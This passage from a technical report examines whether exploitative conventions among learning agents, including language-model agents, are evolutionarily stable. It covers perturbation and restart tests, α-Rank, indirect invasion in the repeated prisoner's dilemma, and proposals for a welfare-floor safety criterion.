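| Hide or scramble labels | The pattern doesn't depend on recognition | Hiding labels can also remove information that fair agents need |
| Force a deviation | The partner's response keeps the deviation from spreading | A longer or larger deviation might succeed |
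| Change learning rates | The pattern doesn't depend on who adapts faster | Slow learners may merely take longer to leave |
| Restart from many seeds | The pattern has a large basin of attraction | The seeds cover only the starting points the designer allowed |

Seeing a pattern return after a disturbance is stronger evidence of stability than seeing it persist undisturbed. Calvano and colleagues' sellers returned to high prices after a forced price cut and, after some relearning, when they were given new partners. A pattern that has persisted so far may still change later, as in the metastable phase, so the observation period should be much longer than the slowest recovery seen after a small disturbance.

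The rate at which newcomers arrive matters. Benford and Lehre (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*, analyse two populations that evolve against each other through selection and random mutation. They call the populations stable if, when at least a share $\gamma$ of all cross-population pairs starts at a strict Nash equilibrium, the share stays at or above $\gamma$ for a time that grows exponentially with population size, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially.

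Their sufficient condition applies to the 70–30 bargaining convention. Suppose at least 81% of dark–light pairs follow the convention, as when 90% of each group does. To fill each place in the next generation, selection draws two agents from the group at random, has them play the same random partner, and copies the one that earns more. If shares $a$ and $b$ of the two groups follow the convention, the chance that the copied agent from the first group follows it is at least

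$$b\,(2a - a^2) + (1-b)\,a^2,$$

because a partner that follows the convention always favours another follower, and a partner that doesn't might favour the alternative. With $a = b = 0.9$, the chance is 0.972. Mutation must then leave a follower unchanged with a probability above $0.9/0.972 = 0.926$ to keep the share from falling. In a large population, the unequal convention therefore lasts if fewer than about 7% of agents switch at random in each generation. Benford and Lehre also prove that no such algorithm is stable if mutation is too strong, so a test with few newcomers doesn't show what many would do.

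Restart tests need more runs than most experiments provide. If none of $n$ independent runs ends in exploitation, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true frequency of exploitation is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. This limit is 45% for five runs and 31% for eight, and it takes 59 runs to bring it below 5%.

### Ranking populations without losing the cycles

Population-level ranking tests what selection would do with a given set of strategies or trained agents. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) starts from a table of the average payoffs each agent earns against each of the others. In the two-role version, each role has its own population. The state of the system is a strategy profile, which lists the one strategy that everyone in each population plays.

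Now and then, one member of one population switches to a random new strategy. Its new strategy either takes over the population or dies out before the next switch occurs. If it earns $\Delta$ more than the old strategy, it takes over with probability

$$\rho = \frac{1-e^{-\alpha\Delta}}{1-e^{-m\alpha\Delta}},$$

where $m$ is the population size and $\alpha$ the strength of selection. If the payoffs are equal, $\rho$ is $1/m$. These probabilities define a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. The α-Rank score of a profile is the share of time the chain spends there in the long run.

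In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy scores exactly one third, as would three equally good strategies, but the chains differ. With $m = 50$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, a single paper player takes over a population of rock players with probability 0.18, nine times the probability under pure chance, while a single rock player almost never takes over a population of paper players.

The method also reveals a cycle in extortion. Suppose two populations of 50 can play always-cooperate, Extort-2 or always-defect in the standard game, and selection is very strong. The chain then has the following long-run distribution.

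| Profile | Share of time |
|---|---|
| Both always defect | 83.9% |
| One plays Extort-2, the other always cooperates | 6.5% |
| One always defects, the other plays Extort-2 | 6.3% |
| One always defects, the other always cooperates | 3.2% |
| Both play Extort-2 | 0.1% |

The chain goes round as follows:

1. While one population extorts a cooperative one, a defector appears among the extortioners and takes over, because it earns 5 instead of 3.5.
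2. The cooperators now earn nothing, so defectors or extortioners replace them.
3. Defectors and extortioners earn 1 against each other, so chance alone can bring extortioners into either population.
4. Once one population extorts, cooperating earns the other 2.25 instead of 1, and extortion returns, sometimes in the opposite direction.

Whenever either population cooperates, the other is exploiting it. Scoring strategies separately would hide this pattern. Each population spends 89% of its time defecting, 6% extorting and 5% cooperating, so exploitation would look minor.

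α-Rank has its own blind spots. It excludes lasting mixtures within a population, such as the stable mixture of 2/7 extortioners with unconditional cooperators. It gives both populations the same rate of change, so it can't reproduce the advantage of slowly evolving hosts. The single-population version compares only what two strategies earn against each other. It would therefore favour Extort-2 over win-stay, lose-shift, ignoring the low payoffs that extortioners earn among themselves.

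The computation grows polynomially with the number of profiles, but that number grows exponentially with the number of roles. With 13 agents available for each role, two roles give 169 profiles and four roles give 28,561.

### Combining the tests

Putting the cheap tests first can save much of the cost of the later ones:

1. Force deviations, swap partners and hide labels while the agents' parameters stay frozen. This identifies what the agents respond to and needs no training.
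2. Search for the victim's best response, using several starting points and a search that has already found a planted weakness. A substantial gain means that the victim is failing to find a better strategy.
3. Run the same search for the exploiter. If it could gain, the pattern depends on its not learning or on how the others would react.
4. Turn learning back on for everyone, disturb the agents slightly and measure whether they return. Repeat with newcomers and different learning rates, and watch for slow drift in the payoffs.
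5. Retrain the whole system from many seeds to estimate how often the pattern arises.
6. Measure payoffs between all the resulting types of agent and apply α-Rank, to see whether selection would preserve the pattern or cycle through it.

If the first three steps show that the victim could easily do better, an operator can repair the victim before running the rest. A pattern that passes the second and third steps appears close to a Nash equilibrium, though the search may have missed a better strategy. If it also passes the fourth, it withstands learning and so counts as an exploitative equilibrium in this report. The last two steps measure how common the pattern is and test whether it would persist if the agents were replaced.

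For large models, training takes most of the computation. Testing two agents from three starting points each takes six training runs, and the restarts could add 59 runs of the whole system. Timbers and colleagues' experiments in large games used 68 of Google's specialised AI chips for a day, with networks far smaller than current language models. Piche and colleagues reduced the computation by training small add-on modules called LoRA adapters instead of whole models, but the models still had to play out every game. Computing a full Jacobian is infeasible with billions of parameters. An investigator could instead perturb a few behavioural measures, such as each agent's four memory-one probabilities, and estimate how learning changes them, but this would miss any instability those measures don't capture.

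Parts of the procedure have precedents in experiments with language models. For the first step, *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) replaced a partner's strategy midway through a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the models detected the switch and adapted. Piche and colleagues' experiments are the closest precedents for the second and third steps. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) calculates exploitability exactly, but for strategies that a model proposes for both sides of a zero-sum game. It therefore tests whether the model can find an equilibrium, not whether interacting agents have settled into one.

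Experiments with language models have used few restarts, with only five seeds in Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaping experiments. For the last step, *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) built payoff tables for 13 language models from recorded bargaining, trading and persuasion games, but solved them for Nash equilibria rather than using α-Rank. The largest gap is in the fourth step. Rudd-Jones and colleagues tested their diagnostics on at most three agents with small networks, and there seems to be no published test of whether language-model agents return to an exploitative pattern when they all resume learning after a disturbance.

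## Evolutionary stability as a safety criterion

Stability is a problem when agents exploit one another, but it is useful when they behave well. If a population already cooperates and its strategy is evolutionarily stable, an agent that deviates because of a bug, a malicious prompt or further training earns less than the agents around it. Agents and users who copy successful behaviour have no reason to copy it, so the population keeps cooperating without a supervisor. A designer can check for this stability in advance from the payoffs, without knowing how the agents reason. The agents don't need good intentions, because each does best by keeping to the strategy.

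### Rules that agents have a reason to keep

Researchers on multi-agent systems have proposed using the criterion this way. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2017) sets out a method for designing rules that artificial agents will follow for their own benefit. *Off-line synthesis of evolutionarily stable normative systems* (2018) extends the method. The project's entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists the ESS as a central tool.

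The test case is a simulated road junction. In the 2017 version, a car gets 1 for driving on safely, 0.7 for stopping and 0 for colliding. When two cars approach the junction, each can follow one of four rules: never give way, always give way, give way to a car on the right, or give way to a car on the left. If everyone gives way to the right and each car is equally often on either side, cars average 0.85. In that population, a car that always gives way averages 0.70, one that never does averages 0.50, and one that gives way to the left averages 0.35. Giving way to the right is an ESS because every alternative scores lower, and by symmetry so is giving way to the left.

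The 2018 program simulates traffic, records the situations that lead to collisions and generates possible rules for each. Rules that perform better than average then spread. In all 1,000 runs, the cars settled on a shared set of rules that prevented collisions. These sets covered 89 situations on average. At the junction, the cars gave way to traffic from the right in 49% of cases and from the left in 51%.

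Morales and colleagues then tested one set of rules in 100 more runs, each with 100 cars and 400 rounds. In every round, the program picked ten cars and replaced about a tenth of each one's rules with random alternatives. The cars returned to the original rules in all 100 runs. This is a mild test, because in each round only about one car in 100, on average, changed its rule for any given situation, while about half of the cars would have to change a rule about who gives way to overturn it.

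The outcome also depends on the cars' payoffs. When stopping was as bad for a car as colliding, the cars adopted rules that prevented no collisions. When stopping was as good as driving on, they all stopped at the junction and stayed there. Morales and colleagues call both outcomes evolutionarily stable because every car had adopted the same rules and kept them for many rounds. Neither outcome meets the formal definition, because in the two-car game a car that gave way to the right would do exactly as well as the others.

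Morales and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot produce rules for a goal that conflicts with the agents' own. They also assume that the agents' preferences and behaviour stay fixed.

### Unequal conventions pass the test

The ESS condition compares the payoffs of different strategies but sets no minimum for any of them. This matters most when the two sides of an encounter always have different roles, such as buyer and seller. Selten's *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts* (1988, first published in 1980) shows that in such encounters a pair of strategies is an ESS exactly when it is a strict equilibrium.

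Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, gives a short proof. Let each agent carry a rule $(x, y)$, meaning "play $x$ in role 1 and $y$ in role 2", and let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the payoffs in the two roles. A strict equilibrium is evolutionarily stable because any change to an agent's rule lowers at least one of $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ and raises neither.

For the other direction, suppose $(x, y)$ is an ESS but some alternative $y''$ earns as much as $y$ against $x$. A mutant with the rule $(x, y'')$ then ties with the residents, so the second part of the ESS condition has to decide. It requires

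$$\pi_1(x, y'') + \pi_2(x, y) > \pi_1(x, y'') + \pi_2(x, y''),$$

which reduces to $\pi_2(x, y) > \pi_2(x, y'')$ and contradicts the tie. An agent in role 2 only ever meets agents in role 1, where mutants and residents behave alike, so meetings between mutants can't break the tie.

The 70–30 bargaining convention between labelled groups, its reverse and equal sharing are all strict equilibria, so all three pass the test of evolutionary stability. A designer cannot use the test to choose among them.

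Geritz stresses that any difference can distinguish the roles, as long as both players recognise it. In the hawk-dove game with a resource worth 2 and a payoff of −4 for losing a fight, "owners fight, intruders yield" is an ESS, and so is the opposite. Even "the weaker animal fights, the stronger yields" is an ESS, provided that the stronger would win less than two thirds of fights between them.

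Some exploitative patterns fail the evolutionary stability criterion. The lopsided pair of identical learners is not a strict equilibrium, because either player could earn just as much by switching to another reactive strategy with the same overall rate of cooperation. This pattern therefore fails the criterion even though learning can sustain it, while the 70–30 convention passes.

Economists have found a similar problem with the idea that competition removes discrimination. Onuchic describes Kenneth Arrow's argument that unprejudiced employers should earn more and eventually take over the market. In a later model by Black, looking for work takes time, so workers who expect some employers to turn them away accept lower wages elsewhere. Even unprejudiced employers then pay them less, and prejudiced firms can stay in business.

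The obvious fix is to add a welfare floor, a minimum payoff that a stable state must provide. The floor has to apply to each role separately, because the average payoff in a mixed pair is 50 under both the 70–30 convention and equal sharing. Setting it at the security level, the payoff an agent can guarantee itself, would be too low, because light agents already get that amount, 30, under the convention. A floor of 50 would allow only equal sharing. The floor must also cover people outside the game, such as buyers who pay more when sellers keep prices high.

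Someone has to choose the floor, and some games have no stable state that meets it. In Chicken, both strict equilibria are unequal. A designer can sometimes solve this by changing who takes which role. At the junction, one car gets 1 and the other gets 0.7, but every car is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, so the same car doesn't always get less. If one manufacturer's cars always went first, the rule would be just as stable, but the other manufacturer's cars would always wait.

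Another option is to hide the labels or make them harder to read. In Geritz's model with the payoffs above, a convention based on roles survives only if finding out one's role lowers an animal's payoff by less than 0.5. Without the convention, animals go back to fighting some of the time and average 0.5, compared with the 1 they could average by following roles they learned without losing any payoff. A group that always had to yield would still be better off, because it got nothing under the convention.

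Morales and colleagues plan to add sanctions for cases in which agents' interests conflict with the designer's. In the demand game, a fine of slightly more than 20 for asking for 70 would be enough. A dark agent facing a light agent that asks for 30 would then do better by asking for 50, after which the light agent could safely ask for 50 too. But someone would have to observe the requests and collect the fines, and an ESS was attractive because it would not need this enforcement.

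### Why cooperation in repeated games fails the test

In repeated games the criterion is often too strict to be useful. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) describes a result that Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved in 1987 for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Once a population can contain several kinds of mutant at the same time, no pure strategy is evolutionarily stable. (A pure strategy is one that never chooses its moves at random.)

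To illustrate the problem, suppose everyone plays tit-for-tat and two kinds of newcomer arrive. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round and copies its partner from then on. The table gives long-run payoffs in the standard game and includes an alternator, which switches between defecting and cooperating each round.

| Partner | Tit-for-tat earns | Tit-for-two-tats earns |
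|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 3 | 3 |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 2.5 | 3 |
| Alternator | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Tit-for-tat and tit-for-two-tats always cooperate with each other, so selection favors neither when only these two are present. They differ against suspicious players, which open with defection. Tit-for-tat gets stuck in alternating retaliation with them, while tit-for-two-tats keeps cooperating. A small, steady inflow of suspicious players is therefore enough to make tit-for-two-tats spread.

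Boyd and Lorberbaum's argument generalises this. Players who share a pure strategy follow one fixed sequence of moves when they meet, so they never use most of their possible responses. One mutant can differ in an unused response without doing any worse, and a second mutant can create the situation in which that difference gives the first an advantage.

Everyone still cooperates as tit-for-two-tats replaces tit-for-tat, but the population becomes vulnerable to alternators, which earn 4 against tit-for-two-tats and only 2.5 against tit-for-tat. Once tit-for-two-tats makes up more than a third of the population, an alternator averages more than the 3 that cooperators earn and can invade. Matthijs van Veelen calls this an indirect invasion, in which the spread of a neutral strategy allows a harmful one to invade. He and Julián García later proved that, when the game is likely enough to continue,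 every equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma is vulnerable to indirect invasion.

The first step can happen by chance alone. In a population of 300 tit-for-tat players that changes by one agent at a time, a single neutral newcomer has a 1% chance of reaching 100 copies before dying out. If newcomers keep arriving, one will probably reach that number before long.

A population of defectors can also be invaded. Suspicious tit-for-tat ties with always-defect, because neither cooperates first, so it can spread by drift. Ordinary tit-for-tat can then invade, because it averages 2.5 against each suspicious player, while defectors earn 1 from everyone. Evolutionary stability therefore cannot separate good states from bad ones in this game, because both fail the criterion, and the lack of an ESS doesn't make cooperation especially fragile.

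Whether a neutral newcomer spreads and leaves a population open to exploitation depends on which other strategies keep arriving. In a population of tit-for-tat with a few tit-for-two-tats players, the more forgiving strategy scores 1 less per match than tit-for-tat against alternators and 0.5 more against suspicious players, so it spreads only if suspicious players are more than twice as common as alternators. A steady supply of exploiters can thus keep a population from becoming too forgiving. This fits *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), where cooperation is generally stable and mutation makes cooperative states more robust against neutral invasion.

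Tit-for-tat remains unstable even if strategies that tie are treated as a single set. Balkenborg (1994), in *Strictness and Evolutionary Stability*, introduced such sets, called strict equilibrium sets, for games with distinct roles. *Evolutionary games on graphs* defines them by two conditions. Every member must be a Nash equilibrium, and if another strategy does as well against a member, the resulting pair must also belong to the set. Always-cooperate does as well against tit-for-tat as tit-for-tat does, so a set containing tit-for-tat would have to include the pair in which one player always cooperates and the other plays tit-for-tat. That pair is not an equilibrium, because the tit-for-tat player could earn 5 by defecting.

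Mistakes are more effective at removing ties. Boyd showed in 1989 that a strategy can be evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma if players sometimes make the wrong move by accident. Every situation then sometimes arises, so an agent can't change its response to defection without lowering its payoff. But mistakes also lower payoffs, for some strategies by a lot. Two tit-for-tat players who occasionally make mistakes average only 2.25 in the long run, because each mistake starts a round of retaliation.

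A third repair is to assume a finite population and use Stewart and Plotkin's test, which a strategy passes if no newcomer is more likely than chance to replace it. The generous strategies that pass do so against opponents with any length of memory. But neutral replacement is still possible, so the indirect route to invasion remains. The proof also assumes weak selection, meaning that differences in payoff have only a small effect on who copies whom.

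### Waiting for the fair convention

Stochastic stability depends on how many errors it takes to dislodge a population from a state, rather than on whether any newcomer can disturb it. Suppose that leaving an unequal convention takes six errors close together, that leaving a fair one takes nine, and that each error has probability $\varepsilon$. As errors become rarer, the waiting time before the population leaves grows roughly as $\varepsilon^{-6}$ for the unequal convention and $\varepsilon^{-9}$ for the fair one. The population therefore comes to spend nearly all its time at the fair convention, which makes it the only stochastically stable one.

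Unlike the ESS condition, stochastic stability can rank conventions that are all strict equilibria, and in Axtell and colleagues' bargaining model it selects equal sharing. But with an error rate of 1%, a population in the example above would need on the order of $10^{12}$ periods to leave the unequal convention, so this long-run result offers little help to the agents who receive the smaller share.

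The ranking also depends on errors being equally likely in every state. If agents made mistakes 10% of the time under the fair convention and 1% of the time under the unequal one, the waiting times would be about $10^9$ and $10^{12}$ periods respectively, and the population would spend most of its time in the unequal state. Error rates might well differ between states, for example if agents explore less when a wrong move would lower their payoff more.

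Stochastic stability does not inherently favour fairness either. It selects mutual defection in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so a safety criterion based on it still needs a welfare floor.

### Alternatives that nobody listed

An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) resists every alternative, but a designer can check only the alternatives included in a model. For example, Adami and Hintze's equaliser is an ESS if its only rival is the generous cooperator that evolved in their simulations. Both strategies earn 2 against the equaliser, but against the cooperator the equaliser earns 2.125 and the cooperator earns 2.11. The equaliser is no longer an ESS once win-stay, lose-shift is included as a rival.

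A list of situations can be incomplete too. In one of Morales and colleagues' experiments, cars hurried to the junction and became careful only there. A car that stopped to give way would have been hit from behind, so the stable rule was for one of the two cars at the junction to speed up and go first. Rules designed separately for each situation would have made cars at the junction stop and cars behind them keep going. Each rule would have been stable on its own, but together they would have caused collisions.

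Learning agents make the problem harder because they can produce strategies that no designer thought of, such as the handshakes that emerged among Knight and colleagues' evolved players. The best remedy is to train new agents to invade the population, using the same kind of search that looks for a better reply to an exploiter. If many such agents fail, the designer has evidence that invasion is difficult for learners of that kind. A stronger learner might still succeed, so designers have to repeat the test, and pay for the search again, as models improve.

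### Many newcomers at once

The basic ESS condition assumes that mutants are rare and that only one kind arrives at a time. *Evolutionary Stability Against Multiple Mutations* (2012) relaxes the second assumption. It proves that if a strategy resists any two kinds of mutant at once as long as their shares stay below some fixed barrier $\bar\varepsilon$, then it resists any number $m$ of kinds at once, with a barrier of $\bar\varepsilon/m$.

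A designer therefore needs to test only pairs of newcomers, but the guarantee weakens as the number of kinds of newcomer grows. With a barrier of 10% for pairs, the theorem covers 20 kinds only if each stays below 0.5% of the population. Tit-for-tat fails the pair test because tit-for-two-tats and suspicious tit-for-tat can invade it together.

Evolutionary stability assumes that new behaviors start out rare. This is doubtful for deployed AI systems, because a developer that updates a popular model can change a large share of a population overnight. For example, a convention among cars of giving way to the right survives any small group that gives way to the left, but not an update that switches more than half of the cars.

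Newcomers can also coordinate by dealing mainly with one another. In a population that always defects in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a rare cooperator normally earns nothing. But if cooperators arrange to meet each other more than a third of the time, they average more than the 1 that defectors earn and can invade, even though always defecting is an ESS. These newcomers improve the outcome, but a group of exploiters with a shared tag could use the same method.

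The fix is to measure how large a disturbance the population can withstand and compare it with the largest block of agents that any one party controls. But resistance to disturbance protects bad conventions as well as good ones, so a designer who makes a population hard to disturb before checking who gains from its conventions may entrench exploitation.

Huttegger and Zollman, in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, criticise biologists for relying on static concepts such as the ESS, which show that a population is safe from invasion but not that it would evolve. Measuring basins of attraction helps show how likely it is to evolve, but the answer depends on which starting points the designer thinks likely, and a basin in a model is weak evidence about a deployed population that starts somewhere else.

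Finally, the criterion assumes that agents with higher payoffs are copied more, as do the selection experiments with language models. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) assume that evolution maximises individual fitness, which is reasonable for animals because fitness is defined by reproduction. Software users may choose agents for reasons other than payoff, so a newcomer can spread despite a lower payoff.

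A designer can make the stability test stricter by requiring a margin, so that every deviation lowers the deviator's payoff by at least some minimum amount. But cooperative strategies often have no margin. Tit-for-two-tats, for example, ties with tit-for-tat. Leaving the 70–30 convention lowers a dark agent's payoff by 20 and a light agent's by 30, so by this measure the exploitative convention is safer than tit-for-two-tats.

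### What a defensible criterion would require

An ESS is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. All four combinations of stability and fair payoffs occur:

| Pattern | ESS? | Does each side get at least an even split or the payoff for mutual cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing between labelled groups | Yes | Yes |
| 70–30 convention between labelled groups | Yes | No |
| Tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma | No | Yes |
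| Lopsided pair of identical learners | No | No |

Some resistance to change is still necessary if nobody is supervising the agents. It needs to last only as long as the agents are in use, and only against disturbances that could plausibly happen. A defensible criterion would therefore set a floor $w_r$ for the average payoff $\bar u_r$ of each role $r$, including outsiders whom the agents affect, and a period $T$. For every disturbance on a stated list, it would require

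$$\Pr\big(\bar u_r(t) \ge w_r \text{ for every role } r \text{ and every } t \le T\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the chance of failure that the designer accepts. The strategies may change during this period as long as nobody's payoff falls below the floor, so harmless drift from tit-for-tat to tit-for-two-tats would not count as a failure. A later invasion by alternators would count.

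The value of a stability test depends mostly on which disturbances are tested. These should include agents trained to invade, pairs of newcomers that might help each other, a low but constant rate of random errors, and a simultaneous change to the largest block of agents under common control. The simulation also needs a realistic rule for how agents learn and which agents users copy. If the designer doesn't know that rule, the population should pass the test under several.

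Supporting such a claim would take many test runs. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of failure is below 1%, a designer needs 299 independent runs without a failure for each kind of disturbance. The result would hold only for the models, payoffs and disturbances tested, and the designer would have to repeat the runs after any major change.

The ESS condition is still useful as a quick first check. If a rare defector or exploiter gets a higher payoff than the residents, the population is vulnerable as soon as one appears, and an auditor can find this out without a computationally intensive simulation. For games with fixed roles, the auditor can also list every strict equilibrium. When the roles don't affect payoffs, *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* gives a way to predict all the stable payoffs. The auditor can then see which possible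 conventions are exploitative before the agents settle on one.
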